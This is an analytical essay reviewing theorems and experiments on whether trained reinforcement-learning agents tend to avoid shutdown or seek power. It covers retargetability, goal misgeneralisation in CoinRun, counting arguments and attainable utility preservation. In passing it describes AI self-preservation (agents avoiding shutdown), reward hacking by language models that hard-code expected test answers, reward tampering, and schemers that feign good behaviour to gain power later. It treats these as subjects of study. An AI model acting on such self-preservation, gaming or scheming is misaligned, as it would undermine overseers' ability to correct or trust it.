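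The first result lets every final screen have its own reward. Some screens can appear only if the player has left the room. The paper proves that if there are at least *n* times as many of these screens as other reachable ones, an optimal player leaves under at least *n* times as many arrangements of the rewards as it stays. A player might also leave, come back and finish on a screen it could have reached without leaving, but this only adds to the cases in which it leaves. The paper does not count the screens, but it argues informally that leaving makes far more of them possible, because the other rooms contain more items and more places to stand.

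The second result uses four weights, one each for keys, swords, torches and amulets. A player who leaves can finish with just a sword, just a torch or just an amulet instead of just a key. These three swaps give a ratio of at least three to one. The paper states this for all weights, but the last steps of its proof cover only positive ones. With positive weights, an optimal player always leaves, as the key and sword example showed, so the ratio understates the tendency to leave.

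Both results are about optimal players. For a trained network, Turner and Tadepalli start from a published finding that standard DQN scores zero in this game. Picking up the key earns points, so DQN never got the key, which it needs to leave the first room. Any reward based on items would therefore have been zero throughout its training, whatever weight it gave each item. DQN would learn the same behaviour under all weights, so swapping them cannot make it leave the room.

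Shared parameters do not cause this failure. An agent that stored its values in a table but explored in the same way would not have found the key either, so its rewards could not have redirected it.

The earlier argument about swapping the key and sword weights requires an algorithm that explores better than DQN. The argument is informal because it assumes that the algorithm ends up with the best set of items it has learned to collect. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, which returns to places it has already reached and explores onward from them, to be even more retargetable, but they did not train it with permuted weights. They acknowledge that their broader suggestion, that better algorithms tend to be more retargetable, is speculation.

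They use the same reasoning to explain why training agents was not yet dangerous in 2022. An agent that gets a reward of 1 in the game's starting state and 0 everywhere else learns to stay there. If the reward moves to the end of the game, an agent that cannot learn to finish the game will not collect it. They argue that the agents of the time similarly could not learn the complex behaviour needed to stay switched on against their designers' wishes.

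Agents have since become too capable for this to be a general reassurance. *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target* (Turner, 2025) describes language models that write the expected answers to a program's tests into the code instead of solving the problem. These models also start reinforcement learning with much knowledge from pretraining, so they need not find every useful action by chance, as DQN would have had to find the key. Whether an agent could find a way to avoid shutdown now has to be checked case by case. Even if it could, the theorem's first condition also requires that swapping the rewards would lead training to a different result.

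### Two junctions that look the same

Shared parameters can limit an agent even after it has explored everything. The examples in this section are new. In the first, a robot is in a corridor with two junctions. At the first junction, turning left leads to Off and turning right leads to the second junction, where left leads to the Lab and right leads to the Store. Once the robot reaches Off, the Lab or the Store, it stays there. It maximises average reward.

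The camera image is the same at both junctions and the robot has no memory, so its network must choose the same direction at both. Always turning left leads to Off, and always turning right leads to the Store. Reaching the Lab requires turning right and then left, which no setting of the weights can produce. A table with a separate entry for each junction can produce that sequence.

The last column of the table below describes a second layout, in which Off and the Lab have swapped places. In this layout, always turning left leads to the Lab, and the network cannot reach Off.

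| Rewards of Off, Lab and Store | Best choice with a table | Best choice with the network | Network in the second layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 | Off | Off | Lab |
| 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 | Off | Off | Store |
| 0.6, 0.9, 0.2 | Lab | Off | Lab |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.9 | Store | Store | Store |
| 0.2, 0.9, 0.6 | Lab | Store | Lab |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 | Store | Store | Store |

With a table, shutdown is best in two of the six arrangements in either layout. With the network, it is best in three arrangements in the first layout and none in the second. The effect grows with the number of junctions. If ten identical junctions lead to Off and ten rooms, with Off on the left at the first junction, an agent using a table shuts down in one of every 11 arrangements, and an agent using the network shuts down in half of them.

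We can repeat the counting argument for the policies the network can represent. Let C be the set of long-run outcomes that these policies produce, and suppose training finds the best of them. Let φ be a permutation of the states that maps C to itself and maps every outcome in A to one in B. Permuting an outcome and the rewards in the same way does not change the outcome's value, so if *f* is the best member of C under the rewards *r*, then φ·f is the best member under φ·r. The permutation therefore turns rewards that favour A into rewards that favour B, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

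The conclusion covers only a smaller set of policies, C, so the proof can use only the symmetries of C. In the first layout, C contains Off and the Store. Swapping those two maps C to itself, so shutdown is best in at most half of the arrangements. Swapping Off and the Lab no longer helps. If the rewards are 0.9 for Off, 0.6 for the Lab and 0.2 for the Store, the swap gives Off 0.6 and the Lab 0.9, but the network still shuts down because it cannot reach the Lab. With only one useful swap left, the guaranteed ratio in favour of survival falls from 2:1 to 1:1.

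The smaller set may have no useful symmetry. For example, suppose the earlier robot with four states has two buttons. The first moves it from the Dock to the Lab, and back and forth between the Lab and the Store. The second switches it off at the Dock and does nothing in the Lab or the Store. If the Dock, the Lab and the Store all look alike, the network must press the same button in all three. The robot can then either shut down or alternate between the Lab and the Store forever. Permuting the states cannot turn a plan that ends in one state into a plan that alternates between two.

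Shutdown is then best whenever Off's reward is higher than the average of the other two. This is true in four of the six arrangements of the rewards 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, but in only two of the six arrangements of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. With a table, shutdown would be best in two arrangements for both sets of rewards. So for the network, neither option is best in most arrangements in every orbit, and no claim about most reward functions holds.

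### Junctions that are similar but not identical

A large network that can tell the two junctions apart can represent every combination of turns, but what it learns at one junction still affects the other. Suppose the robot learns by following the policy gradient, adjusting the network's weights in the direction that most increases expected reward. We can measure the similarity of the two junctions by the inner product of the network's gradients there, scaled to be 0 for a table with a separate entry for each junction and 1 when the images of the junctions are identical.

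Suppose that in the first layout Off is worth 0.6, the Lab 0.9 and the Store 0.2, and that the robot initially turns left half the time at each junction. The best policy is to turn right and then left, which leads to the Lab. Before training, however, turning right at the first junction is worth 0.55 on average, because the robot is then equally likely to reach the Lab or the Store. Turning left there leads to Off, worth 0.6, so it looks slightly better.

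| Similarity of the junctions | Highest probability of shutdown during training | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.505 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

At the second junction the robot soon learns to turn left, because the Lab is worth much more than the Store. When the similarity is 0.9, most of what it learns there carries over to the first junction, where turning left means shutting down. The robot still eventually learns to treat the junctions differently and goes to the Lab every time. When the junctions are identical, the network can turn left with any probability but must use the same one at both, and the robot settles on shutting down 79% of the time.

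These figures assume exact gradients and unlimited training. If training stopped early, a robot with a similarity of 0.9 might still shut down most of the time under rewards that would send a fully trained robot to the Lab. The behaviour that a given reward produces can therefore depend on the length of training, even when the network can represent every policy. In the second layout, the same kind of carry-over would favour the Lab, because turning left at the first junction leads there.

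### Learners that miss the best representable policy

Some algorithms do not find the best policy their network can represent, however long they train. Q-learning, the method behind DQN, updates its estimate for each action toward the immediate reward plus the highest estimate in the next state. This assumes that the agent can take the action with that highest estimate when it gets there. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018), in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*, point out that a network with shared parameters may be unable to represent any single policy that takes all the actions these updates assume. They call the resulting error delusional bias.

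Their main example is a chain of four states. One action, "continue", moves the agent to the next state. The other, "stop", ends the episode, except that in the first state it has a 10% chance of taking the agent straight to the fourth. Stopping in the first state earns 0.3, continuing in the fourth earns 2 and ends the episode, and nothing else earns anything. The best plan is to continue every time, which earns a total of 2.

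A linear function with two weights estimates the values. It gives continuing an estimated value of 0.8w₁ in the second state and −w₁ in the third, and gives stopping a value of 0 in both. The agent therefore continues in the second state only if w₁ is positive, and in the third only if w₁ is negative, so no weights can represent the best plan. The best representable policy stops in the first state and continues in the fourth if it gets there. Its value is 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5.

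Q-learning does not find that policy either. When it explores randomly on half of its steps, it converges to a policy that stops in the first and fourth states and has a value of 0.3. Its updates conflict because a high estimate for continuing in the third state raises the estimate for continuing in the second, but this increases w₁, which lowers the estimate for the third.

If we treat stopping as shutdown, an optimal agent in this environment never shuts down early. The best representable policy and the learned policy both shut down at the first step 90% of the time, so a theorem about optimal policies would not describe either of them.

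Lu and colleagues argue that the problem affects any function of limited capacity, including a neural network with a fixed architecture, because there is always some combination of actions it cannot represent. A bigger network can represent more combinations, so in a small environment it may be able to represent them all.

They also give an algorithm that removes the bias. For each action, it keeps several possible values, records which weights would make each value achievable, and discards combinations that no weights support. They prove that it finds the best representable policy. In small grid worlds with random features, the standard methods ended with worthless policies in 19 of 20 trials, while the new algorithm did about as well as an unrestricted optimal policy. But the algorithm must repeatedly check whether any weights produce a given combination of actions, which is tractable for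 linear functions but NP-hard for neural networks.

*ConQUR* (Su, Ooi and colleagues, 2020) is a more practical approach for deep networks. It penalises updates that assume incompatible actions, and it can train several networks in parallel, each based on different assumptions. *PC-PG* (2020) instead adjusts the policy directly. In an environment built to show the difference, it is guaranteed to find a policy with a value of almost 1/2, whereas, according to the paper, there is no reason to expect that Q-learning would provably succeed.

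Two algorithms can therefore learn different policies from the same rewards, even when their networks can represent the same policies. Theorem 3.6 allows for this, since f can describe a biased learner as well as an ideal one. But retargetability has to be shown for the particular algorithm, and knowing which policies its network can represent is not enough to show it. These papers measure how much reward an algorithm earns. They don't test how its choices change when the rewards are permuted, so they don't show whether delusional bias makes survival more or less common.

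### What remains if reward is not the goal

Turner's more basic objection to his own early theorems applies even to a network that can represent and find every policy. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that reward is a signal for updating a network, and that the network need not end up valuing it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a can. The updates strengthen whatever computations led the robot to pick up the trash. If the robot later works out that the button causes the updates, it has no obvious reason to seize the button, because its training never strengthened a tendency to seek it.

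Turner argues that training can select for agents that get a lot of reward without producing agents that pursue reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced humans, who mostly do not pursue it. Training selects equally for anything that reliably goes along with reward, as in his example of the red goal. In 2023 he added that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, so it does not directly cover algorithms that plan ahead using predicted rewards.

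This changed how he saw his formal work. In a 2023 post with the same title as the paper *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, he says that the original theorems strongly encourage the mistake of treating reward as the agent's goal, and that the later paper does so less. He also calls the study of optimal policies a "red herring" for alignment. In May of that year he added a note to his work on rewards built from features, saying that the work confuses reward with utility, that real policies are not optimal, and that reward usually serves to supply gradients.

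Others still take reward-seeking seriously. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, calls it a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and requires no unnecessary instrumental reasoning. Turner's 2025 essay also gives it more weight than he once did. In 2022, he argued that an agent would not know about reward early enough in training for reward-seeking to become its main goal, but language models already know the concept when reinforcement learning begins.

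He still expects that ordinary training will not produce an agent that seeks reward for its own sake. He argues that writing expected answers into code is not evidence against this, because it is an unintended way of passing the tests and need not involve caring about the reward signal. He also cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually encouraged its model Claude to tamper with its own reward function, and Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. He acknowledges that this tests only tampering, and that there is no reliable way to tell whether a model chose an action because it would be rewarded.

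Theorem 3.6 does not depend on what goals the network learns, because f(A | θ) is the probability of a behaviour after training on the rewards θ. Suppose the Store is red and the Lab is blue. A robot rewarded for reaching the Store may learn to approach red things, and one rewarded for reaching the Lab may learn to approach blue things. Swapping the rewards then changes where the robot goes, even though neither robot has learned to pursue reward itself.

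The main reason to expect the theorem's first condition to hold no longer applies when rewards only update a network. An agent that always chooses the outcome with the highest reward must change its choice if that reward moves to another available outcome. But rewards that only update a network have no effect until the agent receives them. A robot that never switches itself off during training learns the same thing whatever Off's reward is. A robot that starts out always switching itself off never enters the rooms, so it learns nothing from their rewards. However the rewards are arranged, the first robot stays on and the second switches itself off, because each keeps its initial habits. In a language model, those habits come largely from pretraining.

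Turner and Tadepalli fill this gap with a conjecture that different rewards would train different internal goals into an advanced agent, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change their priorities. On that basis they predict that most reward functions would train such an agent to seek power, which they label as speculation. Even if they are right, the rewards alone do not determine what the agent will do in new situations. For example, a robot that has learned to approach red things would go to the Store in its own building, but might switch itself off in a building with a red off switch.

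## Learned goals in states never seen in training

Krakovna and Kramar prove that, under certain assumptions, most of the goals that fit an agent's training would lead it to avoid shutdown in a new situation. The result applies even if we don't know which of those goals the agent has learned.

### The shutdown theorem

Krakovna and Kramar divide the states into those the agent visited during training and those it did not. They write a reward function as a list with one number per state. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the trained agent's actions in its training states are optimal. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the player moves through a level to reach a coin. If the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training, one compatible goal rewards touching the coin and another rewards reaching the end.

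The agent then enters an unseen state where one action shuts it down. Shutdown leads to a terminal state, also unseen, whose reward the agent receives once. Other actions lead to unseen states, some of which are recurrent, meaning the agent can keep returning to them.

Let V be the discounted number of visits that the agent can make to a recurrent state, where a visit on the first step counts as 1, a visit on the second as γ, and so on. For a room *k* steps away in which the agent can stay,

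V = γ^(k − 1)/(1 − γ).

With γ at 0.9, V is greater than 1 for every room within 22 steps. As γ approaches 1, V grows without limit however far away the room is.

Suppose V is greater than 1 for some room and the agent's goal makes shutdown optimal. Shutdown gives Off's reward once, while going to the room gives at least V times the room's reward, so Off must have the higher reward. If we swap the two rewards, going to the room gives at least V times the higher reward and shutdown gives only the lower one, so the agent now avoids shutdown.

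Each of the *n* recurrent states with V above 1 provides one such swap. No swap changes the reward of a training state, so Krakovna and Kramar conclude that every swapped goal still fits the training. The retargetability theorem then implies that at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or 90% if there are nine suitable rooms. They make six assumptions, which they would like future work to relax or test:

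- The agent learns a goal, which they represent as a reward function.
- Training picks this goal uniformly at random from the training-compatible goal set.
- The environment has finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount rate is high enough that V exceeds 1 for at least one recurrent state.
- The agent cannot get from the new state to any state it visited in training.

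The sign of the rewards matters because the agent receives the terminal reward only once. If every state has a reward of −0.5 and γ is 0.9, the agent's total discounted reward is −5 if it stays on and −0.5 if it shuts down. Swapping the rewards of two states doesn't change these totals, because every state has the same reward.

Thorstad points out that the theorem concerns avoiding shutdown, not acquiring power. An argument for catastrophe would also have to show that agents pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

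### When a swapped goal still fits the training

Even when rewards are stored in a table, a swap that doesn't change the training rewards can produce a goal that does not fit the robot's behavior in training. Suppose that in training the robot always went to the Lab and stayed there for a reward of 0.5 per step, although it could have gone through a door into a Vault. Later, in a new state, it can either switch off or go to the same Vault. If its goal gives Off a reward of 0.9 and the Vault 0.05 per step, it switches off, because staying in the Vault is worth only 0.5 in total. Swapping these two rewards makes the Vault worth 0.9 per step, but a robot with that goal would have gone through the door during training.

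The proof therefore needs a further condition, for example that the agent could not have reached the unseen states from its training states by acting differently. In CoinRun, levels with the coin in a new place satisfy this condition, because no action moves the coin.

Replacing the table with a function causes a more general problem. Krakovna and Kramar, following Ngo, Chan and Mindermann's *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), describe a goal as a set of internal representations of favoured and disfavoured outcomes, or state features. Their proof requires a separate, freely adjustable number for every unseen state, which an agent that favours certain features does not have.

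### A goal with three features

An example that is not in their paper shows how much this matters. Suppose a robot's goal gives each state the reward

R(s) = w₁ × chargers + w₂ × people + w₃ × trees,

where the features count what is in view and no weight is negative. The robot trained indoors, where it could stay at a Dock with one charger in view or in a Lab with one person in view. It never saw a tree. In a new building, it can switch off at a spot with one charger and two people in view, or it can go to any of nine Halls, each with two chargers in view, and stay there. Let γ be 0.5, so that staying in a Hall pays twice the Hall's reward in total.

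If the learned goal gives the Dock 0.1 and the Lab 0.4, then w₁ is 0.1 and w₂ is 0.4. Off is then worth 0.1 + 2 × 0.4 = 0.9 and each Hall is worth 0.2, although the robot has never visited any of them. Shutdown is optimal because 0.9 is greater than 2 × 0.2. The next step in the proof is to swap the values of Off and one Hall, but no weights can do this while keeping the Dock at 0.1 and the Lab at 0.4.

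In general, if an unseen state's features are a weighted sum of the features of training states, its reward is the same weighted sum of their rewards. All such weighted sums of features form the span of the training features. The training states' rewards determine the reward of every unseen state whose features lie in this span, so those rewards can't be swapped while the training rewards stay fixed.

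The robot's training does not determine the exact rewards of the Dock and the Lab, because any goal that makes the robot's actions optimal fits the training. If the robot always chose the Lab over the Dock, every goal in which w₂ is at least as large as w₁ fits. Shutdown is optimal in the new building whenever w₂ is more than 1.5 times w₁. If we draw both weights uniformly between 0 and 1 and keep the pairs that fit the training, shutdown is optimal for two thirds of them. Under the theorem, that share would be at most one tenth. If Off and the nine Halls each had a separate reward, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown would be optimal in one of every 5,120 draws on average.

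Different features could have had the opposite effect. If one charger and two people were visible from each Hall, but only one charger and no people were visible from the off switch, shutdown would not be strictly better under any nonnegative weights.

Suppose that a tree is visible from each Hall. Each Hall's reward becomes 0.2 + w₃, and training doesn't constrain w₃ because no training state had a tree. With w₁ and w₂ as before, the robot avoids shutdown if w₃ is greater than 0.25. The swap is still impossible, because Off is worth 0.9 whatever w₃ is. The Halls' rewards also change together, so if w₃ is uniform between 0 and 1, the robot avoids shutdown with probability 3/4 however many Halls there are. Allowing *n* different swaps requires at least *n* independent ways to change the weights without changing the training states' rewards. A table has enough of these, but the only one for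 this goal is to change w₃.

### What a neural network adds

A large network can often represent the swapped goal. Its last hidden layer may output far more features than there are training states, and the earlier layers can change as well. Many settings of the weights can then give the same rewards in training states but different rewards in unseen ones, though training does not choose among these settings uniformly.

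The linear example shows this if the robot learns its weights from rewards. Each update adds a multiple of the visited state's features to the weights. No training state has a tree in view, so w₃ keeps its initial value. If all the weights start at 0, the final weights are a linear combination of the training states' features, so an unseen state's learned reward depends only on how its features overlap with theirs. If the weights start at random values, the part of the weight vector orthogonal to the training states' features keeps its initial value.

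For small steps in a neural network, the neural tangent kernel plays the role of this overlap, although it can change during training. An unseen state that the network treats as similar to a training state will tend to get a similar reward, even if other weights would fit the training data equally well and give that state a very different reward. This reasoning applies most directly to a network that learns to predict rewards. An agent's goal, if it has one, forms inside a network that learns to act, so we need experiments to see how that goal extends to new states.

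### CoinRun and its successors

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated CoinRun levels for 200 million steps. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, and it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but appears to pursue a goal other than the one its designers rewarded.

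An agent that ignores the coin may still run into it. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a normally trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more reliably when 2% of training levels put it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins somewhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them wherever they were.

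The agents applied what they learned in a few levels with moved coins to the rest, as we would expect if they used shared features. This is hard to explain if training draws a table of rewards at random, because adding them would then restrict the rewards only in those levels.

More variety in training did not always help so quickly. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in a maze, always placing it in the top right corner. The agents then went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Placing the cheese at random within a larger region during training improved the results, but the agents kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

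*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies which training objectives allow this failure. An agent that approximately maximises its average reward can misgeneralise. If only one level in 1,000 distinguishes the coin from the end of the level, pursuing the wrong one barely lowers the agent's average reward. The alternative is to minimise the largest expected regret, where regret is the gap between the reward the agent gets and the most it could have got. Rare levels then matter as much as common ones, and the paper proves that approximately achieving this objective rules out goal misgeneralisation. In its grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training on random levels, though they did not always find a policy that minimises the largest expected regret.

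### Values and rewards that networks compute

The CoinRun agents also provide evidence about how a network estimates future reward in unfamiliar states. Each agent had an actor, which chose actions, and a critic, which estimated future reward, and the two shared layers. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images and found that they were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. The presence of a coin made no discernible difference.

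They then let the agent pass through the wall at the end. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just left of the wall, but the agent went through and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. The actor and the critic had learned from the same rewards but generalized from them differently. If an agent like this has a learned goal, its value estimates may not show what that goal is.

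Reward models, networks trained on human judgements to score an AI's outputs, are an even more direct example of learned rewards. Ngo and colleagues describe language models that exploited errors in their reward models by producing text that scored very highly but that human raters judged to be bad. Each reward model scored these texts with the same weights it used for all others, so it generalised systematically rather than arbitrarily, but the scores were still wrong.

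### Predicting preferences from shared features

Brown and Young (2026) ran the most detailed recent experiment on how goals extend to new objects, in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 298 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Some agents had a single goal object, and others had two to reach in succession. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, including objects with a colour or shape that no goal object had in training. For each pair, they recorded which object the agent reached first in each of 100 mazes.

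They tested whether the choices were coherent by giving each object a score for each agent and using the scores to predict choices between other pairs. The scores correctly predicted the object chosen more often in 89.73% of these pairs. This supports the assumption that agents learn something like a goal, at least in mazes. But agents tended to prefer objects that shared features with their training goals, especially shape, a pattern that drawing the scores uniformly would not produce.

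Brown and Young explain this with a model that adds up a learned value for each feature. Training on a goal object changes the feature values only in a direction set by that object's features, much like the updates in the linear example. If all values start at 0, another object's value after training is

value of the goal object × similarity(other, goal)/similarity(goal, goal).

Under the similarity measure, some features can count more than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. In the simplest case, all features count equally and don't interact, so an object with one of the goal's two features gets half the goal's value, and an object with neither gets 0.

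The model also describes what happens when the goal changes. Suppose training raises the current goal's total value to 1, first for a red cross and then for a red diamond:

| | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on the red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After further training on the red diamond | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When the second stage begins, the red diamond is already worth 0.5 because it is red, so training adds only 0.25 to each of its features. The value of crosses does not change. After this training, a red cross is worth 1.25 and a red diamond 1, so the agent prefers its old goal to its current one. These numbers are for the simplest case, but Brown and Young saw the same effects in their agents. Values from the first stage persisted, shared features became stronger, and new features gained less value when the two goals had a feature in common.

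The fitted model has 57 parameters for all 298 agents, each with a network of 4.8 million parameters. When fitted only to agents trained in one stage, it could predict the preferences of agents trained in two stages. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the variation.

The features that matter most can depend on the setting. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. Brown and Young found a tendency to favour shape over colour, using the same kind of network and the same learning algorithm. They tested only mazes, trained each agent once, and did not include an off switch among the objects.

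### Can we count the goals that fit?

The most disputed of Krakovna and Kramar's assumptions is that rewards are drawn uniformly. No uniform distribution exists over an unbounded set of rewards, but their argument would work for any distribution that is symmetric across the unseen states. The dispute is about whether training resembles such a draw.

Ngo and colleagues argue that, all else being equal, networks are more likely to learn goals that consistently correlate with reward, and that training also favours simple goals, which need not be desirable. A network might also learn rules about its own conduct instead of preferences over outcomes, and a list of rewards for states would describe such rules poorly.

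Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue against counting arguments in general. They respond to the claim that training will probably produce schemers, which are AIs that behave well in order to gain power later, because more goals are compatible with scheming than with honesty. They reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. For example, a network trained on 992 of the 100 million four-digit addition problems learned to solve new ones, even though the functions that answer those 992 correctly and most of the others incorrectly vastly outnumber the functions that add correctly.

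Networks can represent functions that generalise badly. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to fit their training data almost perfectly while doing no better than chance on new data. These networks were often close, in weight space, to ones that generalise well, so ordinary training could have found them but did not.

This objection applies to a uniform draw from the training-compatible goal set. If a new CoinRun level had 1,000 positions with independently drawn rewards, the right-hand end would have the highest reward in one draw out of 1,000, but the trained agents usually went there. Even if the theorem is meant to predict only whether an agent avoids shutdown, not where it goes, the draw must still treat Off and the other unseen states alike. The evidence that agents generalise by similarity gives us no reason to expect that.

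Some people have replied to Belrose and Pope that one should count settings of the network's weights rather than functions. Many more settings produce a simple function than a complicated one, so this count correctly predicts that networks generalise. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) developed a way to estimate the volume of weight space around a trained network in which behaviour stays similar. This volume shrinks as a language model trains, as they expected if small volumes correspond to complex functions. They consider their results consistent with the hypothesis that networks generalise well mainly because simple functions take up more volume and training is therefore more likely to find them.

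*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) argues that large volume results from a bias towards simplicity and does not by itself explain generalisation. Whether a function generalises well also depends on which new cases one tests. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes a proof that, in wide networks, functions computable by much narrower networks occupy disproportionately large regions of weight space. It leaves open whether this bias extends to everything that a short program can compute, and what the bias implies for practical training methods.

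Counting weights therefore gives a better account of generalisation, but nobody has used it to estimate the share of weight settings that fit an agent's training and lead it to avoid shutdown. A goal's simplicity is not enough to predict whether an agent will avoid shutdown either. For example, an agent that has learned the simple goal "go right" will avoid an off switch on its left but run into one on its right.

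Another reply to Belrose and Pope is that an agent capable of scheming could have almost any goal and still do well in training, because behaving well would help it keep that goal. The CoinRun agents were far too simple to do this, so how they generalised is little evidence of how such an agent would. If the reply is right, training would restrict a capable schemer's goals much less than it restricted those of the CoinRun agents, but that would not make all the compatible goals equally likely.

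*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares the problem to Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability is 1/3 if we draw the chord's endpoints uniformly, 1/2 if we draw its distance from the centre, and 1/4 if we draw its midpoint. In the example of the robot and the nine Halls, the probability that shutdown is optimal also depends on what we draw at random. It is 1 in 5,120 if we draw a separate reward for each state, and 2 in 3 if we draw the feature weights.

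A commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* objected that friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of sampling goals, unless we built specific information into the sampling. The author answered that genomes for animals with legs would be similarly rare among possible genomes that produce something as intelligent as a mouse, yet evolution reliably produces legs. Even without this answer, the objection is weaker for shutdown. A friendly goal has to get many things right, whereas here the agent chooses between switching off and staying on, and which choice is more common depends on which simple way of sampling its goal we use.

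Ngo and colleagues suggest that because many tasks require resources, training may repeatedly reinforce acquiring them until it becomes a goal in itself. This route to power-seeking does not require counting goals. Langosco and colleagues saw a small example in a maze where agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

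## Experiments with randomly drawn, structured rewards

A simple way to test the claim that most reward functions favour keeping options open is to draw many rewards at random, train a network on each, and count the agents that avoid shutdown. Researchers have trained agents on random rewards for years, but usually for other reasons, such as limiting the damage an agent does or preparing it for tasks not yet specified.

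### Attainable utility preservation in gridworlds

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a method for avoiding damage that a designer forgot to penalise. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a factory robot whose faulty reward leads it to break expensive equipment. Correcting the reward afterwards does not repair the equipment. AUP penalises the agent for changing its ability to earn a set of auxiliary rewards, in the hope that the agent will also stay able to earn the reward its designers should have given it.

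For an auxiliary reward Rᵢ, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest discounted total of that reward the agent can get after taking action *a* in state *s*, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent trains on

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × (sum of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|)/(sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅)),

where R is the reward for its task and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small gridworlds, using 30 auxiliary rewards by default. Each auxiliary reward gave every state a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent learned the values Qᵢ in tables. In one gridworld, an agent using ordinary Q-learning pushed a crate into a corner and could not get it out again. With AUP, the agent reached its goal without trapping the crate. Five auxiliary rewards were enough for this, even though they were random and not designed to protect the crate.

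A made-up example suggests why so few auxiliary rewards can be enough. Suppose an action permanently locks five of ten rooms, and a far-sighted agent can stay forever in any open room. If the rooms' rewards are independent and identically distributed, the best room under a given auxiliary reward is one of the locked ones with probability 1/2. The chance that locking the rooms lowers none of five auxiliary values is therefore 1/32.

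Another of the gridworlds has an off switch, and the episode ends unless the agent disables it within two steps. Turner and colleagues wanted the agent to leave the switch alone. An agent trained only on the task disabled it. So did a version of AUP that penalised only losses of ability, because disabling the switch does not reduce any auxiliary value. The full version, which also penalises gains, left the switch alone when it could plan ahead with a model of the environment.

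The full version also failed without a model. It compared disabling the switch now with doing nothing for one step and then acting optimally for the auxiliary reward, which would mean disabling the switch one step later. With an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step the agent is on, and the paper's discount rate of 0.996, those two plans differ in value by 1, while disabling the switch and being shut down differ by 250.

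These results confirm that staying on increases the agent's ability to earn the auxiliary rewards, but the setup guarantees this. The auxiliary rewards are never negative, and the agent earns nothing after the episode ends, so shutdown is the worst outcome under every draw. The experiment therefore cannot measure how often a random reward would favour shutdown.

### One learned feature in SafeLife

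SafeLife is a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. Its levels have billions of states, compared with dozens in the earlier gridworlds. If a reward gave each of those states an unrelated number, an agent could not learn values for it, because experience in one state would not help the agent predict the reward in another.

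*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) therefore used an auxiliary reward that a network computes from the image of the level. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps to collect images. The researchers then trained an autoencoder, a network that here compressed each image to a single number and tried to reconstruct the image from it. They used that number as the auxiliary reward.

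A second network spent a million steps learning the values for this reward. In the basic setup, the agent then trained for 3.9 million steps on

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/k) × sum of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where *k* is the number of auxiliary rewards, which was 1 in the main experiments. The researchers raised λ gradually from 0.001 to 0.1, because an agent that faces a large penalty from the start may learn to do nothing.

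The experiments measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed patterns of green cells, which did not affect its task reward. The baseline was PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, trained on the task reward alone.

| Task | What the agent had to do | Side effects compared with PPO | Task reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | Create grey cells in marked areas | 27.8% | Higher |
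| append-still | The same, with more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
| append-spawn | The same as append-still-easy, with new yellow cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| prune-still-easy | Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

The researchers tested the agents on the levels they had trained on. In a separate test on append-still-easy, some agents played a new level in every episode, and even the worst AUP settings caused fewer side effects than PPO.

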